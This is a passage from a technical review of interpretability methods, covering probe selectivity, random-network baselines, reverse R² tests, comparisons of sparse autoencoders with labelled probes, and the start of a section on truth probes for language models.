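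Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction but don't give one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher for a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule, even if it ends up equally accurate.

### Probes that learn random labels

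For one of the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can predict such tags only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

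| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with a weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have reached a similar score by memorizing words. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, although the probe may not have memorized them.

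Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, lower than the first layer's, but a higher selectivity, 31.4. An untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors had an accuracy of 96.3% and a selectivity of 20.6. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the second layer must rely on something that training produced, since that layer makes it harder to tell which word is which. This is reasonable, but the untrained network's result shows that a layer can have fairly high selectivity without having learned anything. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That may be so, but the word vectors could have encoded it before the layer processed them.

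Pimentel and colleagues also object that choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorizing, even though knowing a language involves memorizing a great many words. Selectivity has this effect because the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with one entry per word.

Newer control tasks test for the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning would let a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by learning only where a state came from. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in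 Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their scores.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, with no correction for the thousands of comparisons it made, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of mistake in studies of networks. The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B copies of the network with new random weights and computes

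p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT.** Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
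- **Coordinates of places, in Pythia-160m.** Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors. Those vectors alone gave an r² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but only slightly improved on the word vectors.

The sentiment result may exaggerate the problem. The study used 1,000 sentences, and BERT has 768 activations per layer, so each probe had nearly as many weights as training examples. The advantage over the random copies grew in later layers, and more data might have made it significant. The result for coordinates is more informative. A linear probe can recover a rough map of the world from Pythia. Training produced this map, but most of it is already in the vectors for the place names.

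### Why random features can be enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why untrained networks do so well. Imagine that each random feature ψ(x; ω) is a wave over the space of inputs, with random settings ω for its direction, frequency and phase. A sufficiently smooth factor z(x), such as an object's position, is an average over all such waves, each with its own weight β(ω):

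z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)].

A layer with d random features contains a sample of d waves. The sample average

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ)

is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. Like the error of an opinion poll, its error shrinks as the sample grows. If no feature exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. For k factors, the total error is therefore at most ε with probability 1 − δ once

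d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

For example, if there are two factors, K = 1 and R = 3, then 3,600 random features guarantee a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability, and the argument does not involve training.

The number of features needed depends on R, which grows with how sharply the factor changes from one input to the next. An object's position changes smoothly as the picture changes, but the truth of a sentence can flip when one word changes, so its R could be so large that no real layer has enough features. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to probes for position or size than to probes for truth. It also shows only that good weights exist, not that training a probe on a limited number of labels would find them.

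### A stricter definition and three tests

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property that random features generally lack. Let z̃(x) be the factors after shifting and rescaling them to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer is a linear world model of the factors, with residual level σ², if

φ(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x) and E‖ε(x)‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖².

Here W is a fixed matrix, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. The sum of W's squared entries, ‖W‖², is the variance that the factors explain linearly, and σ² limits how large the layer's remaining variance can be relative to it. Almost any layer satisfies the definition for some σ². The interesting case is when σ² is small, because the factors then linearly explain most of the layer's variance. The paper proposes three tests for this.

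An ordinary probe predicts factors from activations. The reverse R² is the share of the activations' total variance that a linear prediction from the factors explains. It equals 1/(1 + σ²) for the smallest σ² that fits, so a reverse R² of 0.2 means the layer has four times as much other variance as variance that the factors linearly explain. Neuroscientists use prediction in both directions to compare networks with brains, as in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026).

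In the toy layer, truth accounts for half the variance and being about an animal accounts for the other half, so the reverse R² for truth is 0.5. If we add 98 neurons that each vary as much but are unrelated to either concept, the reverse R² falls to 0.01. The forward R² is 1 in both cases.

The reverse R² also has a ceiling, because r factors can account for at most r directions of variation. The ceiling is the share of the total variance in the r directions where the activations vary most (the leading principal components). For truth, the ceiling is 0.5 in the original toy layer and 0.01 in the enlarged one, and truth reaches it in both. The raw reverse R² can therefore be very low even when it is 100% of the ceiling, as in the enlarged layer.

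The **spectral concentration** test takes the r leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of that variance is linear in the factors. A score near 1 means that the layer's leading components are nearly linear in the factors.

**Transfer.** A probe fitted under one condition should still work under another, such as a different drawing style.

A low score counts against a linear world model, but high scores don't establish one.

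### A simulation with known factors

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random from a square, passed them through 256 random waves, and fed the results to small networks. They left some networks with their random weights and trained others to output the two factors, with or without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

The forward R² of the random networks reached about 1 once they had around 100 neurons, so by then it no longer separated them from the trained ones. These were the results with 1,024 neurons:

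| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Weight decay probably helps because it penalizes the large weights needed to read directions along which the activations vary little. If a direction varies a tenth as much, the readout needs a weight ten times as large, and the penalty on the squared weight is a hundred times larger. Putting the factors where the activations vary most therefore reduces the penalty. In the network with weight decay, two components carried 99.6% of the variance, compared with 25% in a random network.

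The other two tests were less decisive. In random networks, spectral concentration rose with width, reaching 0.71 at 1,024 neurons. To test transfer, the researchers fitted probes near the centre of the square and tested them further out. Probes on wide random networks did nearly as well as those on trained networks. So only reverse prediction clearly separated trained from random networks at the width where forward R² is least informative.

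### Trained vision models

The researchers then built SVG-World, a set of drawings of four people and two animals. They used the horizontal position and depth of each figure as twelve factors, and drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the Wild West. They tested six vision transformers, including DINOv3, which Meta trained without labels, and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They also tested an older design, ResNet-50. Each cell gives the trained network first and then a random copy:

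| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
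| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.27 / 0.46 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | not reported |

Training raised the transformers' reverse R² at least sevenfold, a much larger change than in forward R². Spectral concentration rose from at most 0.04 to between 0.21 and 0.27. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models lie between random features and a linear world model. Larger DINOv3 models predicted the positions at least as well as the small one, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance, as one might expect if larger models represent more information about other things.

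The pixels complicate this conclusion because they predict the positions better than any of the networks. The positions also take up a larger share of the pixels' ceiling than of any transformer's in the table. Those transformer results come from a single summary vector for the whole image. Averaging DINOv3 base's activations over all parts of the image instead raised its share from 0.31 to 0.47, slightly above the pixels' 0.42. The pixels predict the positions well because, when a dark shape moves across a light background, its centre of mass is a weighted sum of the pixels' darkness. So the positions were already easy to read in the picture, random transformer layers made them harder to read, and trained layers did better than random ones but no better than the picture. The gap between trained and random transformers is real, but it needn't mean that training made positions more prominent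 than they were in the input.

The random baseline also depends on how researchers fit the probe. In an earlier analysis with a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, the random copy of DINOv3 base had a forward R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised this to 0.66. Random activations vary much less than trained ones, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and the same penalty lowers its accuracy more.

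The probes transferred only partially between styles. With rescaled outputs, the transferred probes for DINOv3 base had an R² of 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for random copies of the model. CLIP's probes transferred hardly better than those for its random copy, and ResNet-50's did worse.

Another test used 20,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, with 40 yes-or-no attributes of each face as the factors. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, compared with 7% to 11% for random copies. This is a useful check because photographs are much less tidy than drawings, though the forward R² was also only about 0.4.

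A high reverse R² can also be misleading. On dSprites, a set of simple white shapes on black, the random copies of DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained model 0.09, although the trained model predicted the factors better (0.42 against 0.16). The random copies' activations varied almost entirely along two directions, and those directions followed the factors. A layer that tracks little besides a shape's size would score well in reverse even if the shape's position couldn't be read from it. Across three such benchmarks, encoding the same factors differently changed the sign of the difference between trained and random networks in two of six cases.

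### Faithful representations that score low

The main objection to these tests is that a network can represent a concept faithfully even when the concept explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output two properties of its input, an easy one that was a simple linear function and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network was perfectly accurate on both, and its last step read both in the same way. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) defines variance explained in the same way as reverse R², so this network would fail the reverse test for the hard property even though it outputs that property without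 error.

Part of the gap comes from the order in which networks learn the properties. They usually learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A concept's share of the variance therefore depends on training history as well as on how the network uses the concept.

However, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found in *Pretty Linear Liars* that probes without a penalty can predict well from very low-variance directions that hardly affect the output. The network may rely on a low-variance concept direction, as in Lampinen's example, or only the probe may rely on it.

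Curved representations cause a different problem, because R² can be low even when a layer represents the factor perfectly. Suppose a layer places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. If the factor is the day's number, from 0 to 6, the reverse R² is only 0.33 and the forward R² is 0.66. If we instead describe each day by its two coordinates on the circle, both are 1. Lee and colleagues list other curved representations, such as spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric shells for a token's position.

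Curvature can also lower the accuracy of an ordinary probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points out that a linear probe measures the straight-line distance between two groups of activations, not the distance along the curve. Two points on opposite sides of a circle of radius 1 are 3.14 apart along the circle but only 2 apart in a straight line. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the concept isn't linearly readable at that point in the network.

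Kutluozen and colleagues concede both points, and add that their tests undervalue concepts in superposition. They don't expect general-purpose models to be linear world models, because it is useful for such models to represent far more than any one list of factors. Their definition is also stricter than what most users of probes mean by a linear representation. For example, someone who says that truth is a direction in a language model isn't usually claiming that truth dominates the layer. A low score refutes the claim that a concept organises the layer, but one of the layer's many directions may still carry the concept.

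### What each comparison rules out

The weaker claim still needs more support than a high score, and different baselines rule out different explanations. McGrath and colleagues compared their chess probes with probes on the board encoding and on random values. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels, random projections of the activations and surface features of the words as baselines. *Excess Separability* requires a comparison with the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences between two sets of texts. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "emergent" from pretraining, not just decodable, only if the trained network beats an untrained one of the same design.

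| If the probe does clearly better than | This makes it unlikely that | It could still be that |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on shuffled labels | The score is due to chance or overfitting | The probe memorized each word's label |
| A probe on a control task | Memorizing words explains most of the score | The input made the concept just as easy to read |
| A probe on pixels, word counts or fixed word vectors | The layer only passes on what was already easy to read | A random layer would have helped as much |
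| A probe on random copies of the network | The architecture and number of features are enough | Training made a confounder readable, not the concept |

None of these comparisons removes confounders. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, therefore distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A concept is weakly decodable if a probe works on more data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe also works after researchers change the inputs that the concept depends on. Even strong decodability does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

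The choice of baseline also matters for claims about world models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared two image encoders for a navigation task called TwoRoom. Linear probes recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.998 from one encoder and 0.997 from the other, although the encoders' planning results differed. These scores are good evidence that both encoders preserved the agent's position. To show that an encoder made the position easier to find, a probe on its output would also have to outperform a probe on the raw frames, which reached an R² of 0.995 on SVG-World.

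## Whether labelled probes or sparse features recover concepts better

A language model needs to represent far more concepts than any one of its layers has neurons. If each concept gets its own direction, the directions can't all be at right angles, so some overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works only if few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for text because any one passage covers very little of what people write about.

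In most direct comparisons so far, labelled probes have recovered known concepts at least as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers developed SAEs to separate concepts that overlap because of superposition. This overlap is a problem for probes, because a probe that reads one direction also picks up part of every active concept that overlaps with it.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three concepts. Their values z₁, z₂ and z₃ lie between 0 and 1, at most two of them are above zero at once, and their directions are 120 degrees apart:

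a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, √3/2), a₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The activations are φ = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃, so the layer represents all three concepts linearly. But no weighted sum of the neurons equals z₁, because its weight vector would have to be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, and the only such vector in a plane is the zero vector.

The values are still recoverable, because the three directions divide the plane into three sectors. A point between a₁ and a₂ can only come from concepts 1 and 2, and two equations then give their values. If φ = (x, y), the result for the first concept is

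z₁ = max(0, x + |y|/√3).

The absolute value puts a bend in this formula that no linear probe can reproduce.

The problem may not show up in the training data. Suppose a probe has to predict whether z₁ exceeds ½, and its training inputs combine concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. The sum x + y/√3 equals z₁ when concepts 1 and 2 occur together and −z₃ when 2 and 3 do, so a probe that tests whether this sum exceeds ½ is always right in training. On an input that combines concepts 1 and 3, the sum equals z₁ − z₃. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the inputs where z₁ exceeds ½, and its accuracy drops to 62.5%.

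### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activations are a weighted sum of concept directions, as above. Linear accessibility means that each concept also has a weight vector bᵢ that reads its value to within some error ε. Applying bᵢ to the activations gives

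bᵢ·φ = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ).

The term for concept i should be close to zᵢ, and the other terms are interference. If at most k concepts are active and every bᵢ·aⱼ between different concepts is smaller than ε/k, the interference stays below ε. The probe for one concept therefore has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others, but those directions needn't be perpendicular to each other. The probe in the example, (1, 1/√3), is perpendicular to a₂ but not to a₃, so only concept 3 interferes with it.

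For m concepts, random directions meet this condition in about k² log m dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear readout needs at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions, so no arrangement can do much better. Nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Ignoring constants, nonlinear recovery requires about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

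These bounds are for the worst case, because they require the readout to be accurate on every permitted input. On a typical input, much of the interference cancels. If the million directions are random in 4,096 dimensions and the 100 active concepts each have the value 1, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A probe with a threshold of ½ would then detect an absent concept on only about one in 1,500 inputs. But a million such probes would together produce nearly 700 false positives per input, against 100 correct detections. Superposition is therefore a much bigger problem for listing all the active concepts than for testing for one.

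### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to produce the complete list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

- **Encoder:** h = ReLU(W_E φ + b_E). Each entry of h is the value of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.
- **Decoder:** φ̂ = W_D h + b_D. This rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the columns of W_D, which are the dictionary.
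- **Loss:** ‖φ − φ̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, without labels. Among newer designs, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activations from the first part of its dictionary alone, which encourages general concepts to appear there.

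A low loss doesn't guarantee that the features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly by acting as a lookup table, with one active feature per input. The encoder is also limited because it computes each feature from one weighted sum. In the three-concept layer, the formula for z₁ has a different slope on each side of a₁, so no single feature computed this way can equal z₁ on every input.

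### Comparisons on known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes the broadest comparison, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. It mainly used the last token's activations in Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

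The researchers chose one method per task by its validation score, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE probes, and compared the two choices on test data. This avoided the unfair advantage SAEs would have had if the best of a large collection had been picked by test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks when SAE probes were included, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. They had expected SAE features to help when data were poor, but found no meaningful gain with very few examples, very unbalanced classes, or up to half of the training labels flipped.

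Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE probes did slightly better on a single dataset, but a weak baseline may explain the advantage. They took each feature's maximum over all the tokens in a text and did the same for each neuron in the baseline, although taking the maximum works poorly for neurons. In the larger study, SAE probes that used the maximum beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also learn which tokens to weight.

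*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The concepts were automatically written descriptions of SAE features, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average positive and negative activations | 0.942 |
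| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

Most of the SAEs' deficit came from choosing features by their descriptions. Choosing a feature with the labels reduced the gap to the linear probe from 0.245 to 0.023. Wu and colleagues also attribute at least part of the poor result to the descriptions. However, word counts scored almost as well as the features chosen with labels, so these texts are not a demanding test of what either method extracts from the model.

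Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar point about AxBench's other task, changing a model's output by changing its activations. SAE features that they selected and labelled with a supervised procedure came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model.

Karvonen and colleagues scored over 200 SAEs on 35 classification tasks, using only the one, two or five most relevant features from each. The features from every SAE clearly beat the same number of neurons. Sparse features are therefore better candidates than neurons for one-to-one matching with concepts, although a probe that combines all the neurons usually does better still.

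Comparisons from 2026 show much the same pattern:

- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a new type of SAE that beat earlier ones on the SAEBench tasks, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.
- In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a linear classifier recognised classes of photographs with an F1 of 0.998, against 0.897 for the best combination of TopK features and 0.752 for ReLU features. The classifier had more supervision, and its score is on the data used to fit it.
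- *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used concepts such as "the subject is 'actor'". Ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed the activations well but matched the concepts less closely than SAEs whose training included labels for them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from a known list of concepts, since the full list is unknown in real models. It puts 16,384 concepts into 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and makes many of them correlated or hierarchical. Linear probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, and the best SAE reached about 0.88. By the formulas above, 34 active concepts need about 210 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 2,000 for linear recovery, so 768 should have been too few for the probes. Their high score suggests that the worst-case bounds are of little use for predicting recovery on typical inputs.

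### Wrong directions in the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that ordinary tests overstate how well linear probes work, because the test inputs combine concepts in the same ways as the training inputs. In their simulations, the task was to tell whether the first concept's value exceeded 0.5. That concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the held-out test.

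They compared SAEs with a method that solves a separate problem for each input. Given a dictionary W, it looks for the feature values h that minimize

½‖φ − Wh‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|.

An algorithm called FISTA starts with every value at zero. It then repeatedly adjusts all the values to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks each one towards zero, setting the smallest to exactly zero. Momentum from earlier rounds speeds this up. A feature set to zero early can return later, when the other values have changed. An SAE's encoder instead makes one pass, using weights fitted to the combinations seen in training.

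To find out which part of an SAE fails, the researchers varied the dictionary and the inference method separately.

| Dictionary | Inference | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The true directions | FISTA | About 97% accuracy, with 50 to 10,000 concepts |
| Learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates | FISTA | 92% against 83% for a linear probe with up to 500 concepts, but worse than the probe with many more |
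| Learned by an SAE | SAE encoder | No consistent advantage over a linear probe |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | No consistent gain over the SAE encoder |

The first row shows that the problem is solvable, since FISTA handles new combinations almost perfectly when given the true directions (an oracle dictionary). The last row shows that better inference doesn't solve it when the dictionary comes from an SAE. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main fault, and direct measurements support this. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, whether an SAE or the alternating method had learned them. With 100 concepts, both the alternating method and the TopK SAE exceeded 0.9, so the directions become harder to learn as the number of concepts grows.

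The swap shows that replacing the encoder isn't enough, but the usual encoder can fail even with a correct dictionary, as it would in the three-concept layer. More elaborate inference doesn't always lead to a better dictionary either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs that pick their features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. These SAEs improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlaps between directions, without learning the true concepts.

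Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the alternating method on two language models. They fitted a logistic regression to the output of each method on eight text-classification datasets.

| Mean test accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE features | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

In Gemma, FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the plain probe on six. But its average lead over the probe was 0.17 percentage points in both models, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. These tests also didn't hold out any combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say no public natural-language benchmark does, so the failure they found in simulations remains untested in real models.

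### One concept, several features

A dictionary that reconstructs the activations well may not have one feature that matches a given human concept. One reason is splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives an example from a dictionary of about 131,000 features. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The feature therefore covers only the English part of what a bilingual reader would consider one concept.

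Another reason is absorption, which can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose the activations for a pig are m + p, where m is the direction for "mammal", p is the direction for "pig", and the two are at right angles and have length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction would give both the value 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could instead learn a single pig feature with direction (m + p)/√2 and value √2, which reconstructs the activations equally well at a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The mammal feature is then 0 for pigs, so it represents "mammal, except pigs". A linear probe along m still gives 1 for every mammal.

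Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, which other features have absorbed. They measured this absorption by treating a labelled probe as the correct answer and checking how much of its direction came from features other than the main ones for that letter. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, absorption got worse in every type of SAE, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Reconstruction and the scores for automatic descriptions generally improved at the same time, so a user who checked only those would not notice the problem.

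SAE features also depend on the random starting point, so a concept may be missing from one dictionary and present in another. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty doesn't have this problem, because its loss has a single minimum that training reaches from any starting point. The resulting probe can still change with the training examples.

### Whether people find sparse features clearer

Sparse features are meant to recover concepts that someone has already defined, but people also want to be able to look at an unfamiliar feature and understand it. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 560 participants for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed attention checks and a practice session.

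The researchers started from 80 neurons in ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and factorized the layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the neuron or the new direction, and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating group.

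| Experiment | Sparse directions | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Both groups of images drawn from similar categories where possible | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| With added computer-generated visualizations | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The advantage was statistically significant each time and larger in deeper layers. But the study compared neurons with sparse directions found by matrix factorization, so it tested neither probes nor SAEs. Colin and colleagues also call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can see that images belong together without knowing what the network detects. The experiments give some reason to expect that people can make sense of sparse features, but they don't show whether a sparse feature matches a concept chosen beforehand.

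### Known concepts and unknown ones

These results suggest using labelled probes for concepts that people can already define and sparse features for those that nobody has thought of. Wu and colleagues similarly note that supervised methods require the concepts in advance, and that the two approaches can complement each other.

The evidence for using probes to find known concepts is strong. SAE features rarely improved on a probe across more than a hundred datasets and 500 artificial concepts. The main reservation is that a probe could fail on new combinations of concepts in ways these tests would not detect.

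The evidence for using sparse features to find unknown concepts is more mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* used SAE features to find wrong labels in CoLA and telltale punctuation in ChatGPT's texts, the kinds of discovery that sparse features are supposed to make possible. But ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems too. For example, the logistic regression classifier trained to tell human text from ChatGPT's responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

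SAE features still have practical advantages. Many already have descriptions on public websites, and the features can separate influences that a probe would merge into one direction. For example, a feature that responds to strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUC of 0.78, which points to a confounder in the data. But the descriptions can be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.99, yet its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone browsing the descriptions for a feature about Italy would have missed it.

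Discovery is hard to score in a real model because nobody knows all the concepts it contains. In SynthSAEBench, where the concepts are known, the best SAE's features matched real concepts fairly well, with an F1 of 0.88. But the benchmark deliberately gives each SAE only 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, since researchers expect real models to have more concepts than any SAE has features, so at least three quarters of the concepts have no feature of their own. An SAE can suggest concepts worth investigating, but it can't show that there are no others. Once someone has named a suggested concept and labelled examples of it, a probe usually measures it better.

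## Whether a probe still tracks the concept on new kinds of input

Most of the scores that favour labelled probes come from test inputs much like the training inputs. These tests rarely show whether a probe tracks the concept or a confounder, because that requires inputs where one is present without the other. Researchers have studied such inputs most thoroughly for truth and correctness in language models, where a reliable probe could flag lies and mistakes.

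### A direction between two properties

Give the concept c and a rival property d the values 1 and −1, and suppose that a layer's activations are

φ(x) = c(x)·a + d(x)·b,

plus variation unrelated to either. Here a and b are the directions in which the two properties move the activations. A simple probe subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples:

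θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. If c and d agree on every training input, θ equals 2(a + b), a mixture of the two directions. On a new input where they disagree, the activations are c(a − b), and the probe's score is

θ·φ = 2c(‖a‖² − ‖b‖²).

The probe therefore tracks whichever property has the longer direction. If the two directions are equally long, as in the toy layer, the probe can't rank the inputs on which the properties disagree.

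Training inputs that break the correlation between c and d reduce the rival's weight in the probe, but a mass-mean probe may need many such inputs. If c and d disagree on a share q of each class, θ becomes 2(a + (1 − 2q)b). If b is at right angles to a and twice as long, then at q = 20% the probe still gets every disagreeing input wrong, and it scores 80% on held-out data of the same kind. It gets the disagreeing inputs right only when q exceeds 37.5%. Logistic regression would need far fewer disagreeing inputs in this noiseless example, because it keeps adjusting its weights until it classifies them correctly.

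Marks and Tegmark prefer the mass-mean probe because of a different case, in which the other property varies independently of truth but its direction b is not at right angles to the truth direction a. Logistic regression then tilts its weights away from b to reduce interference. This improves classification, but the weight vector no longer points along a, whereas the difference of means still does.

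### Statements with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained an earlier truth probe only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark were responding to this failure.

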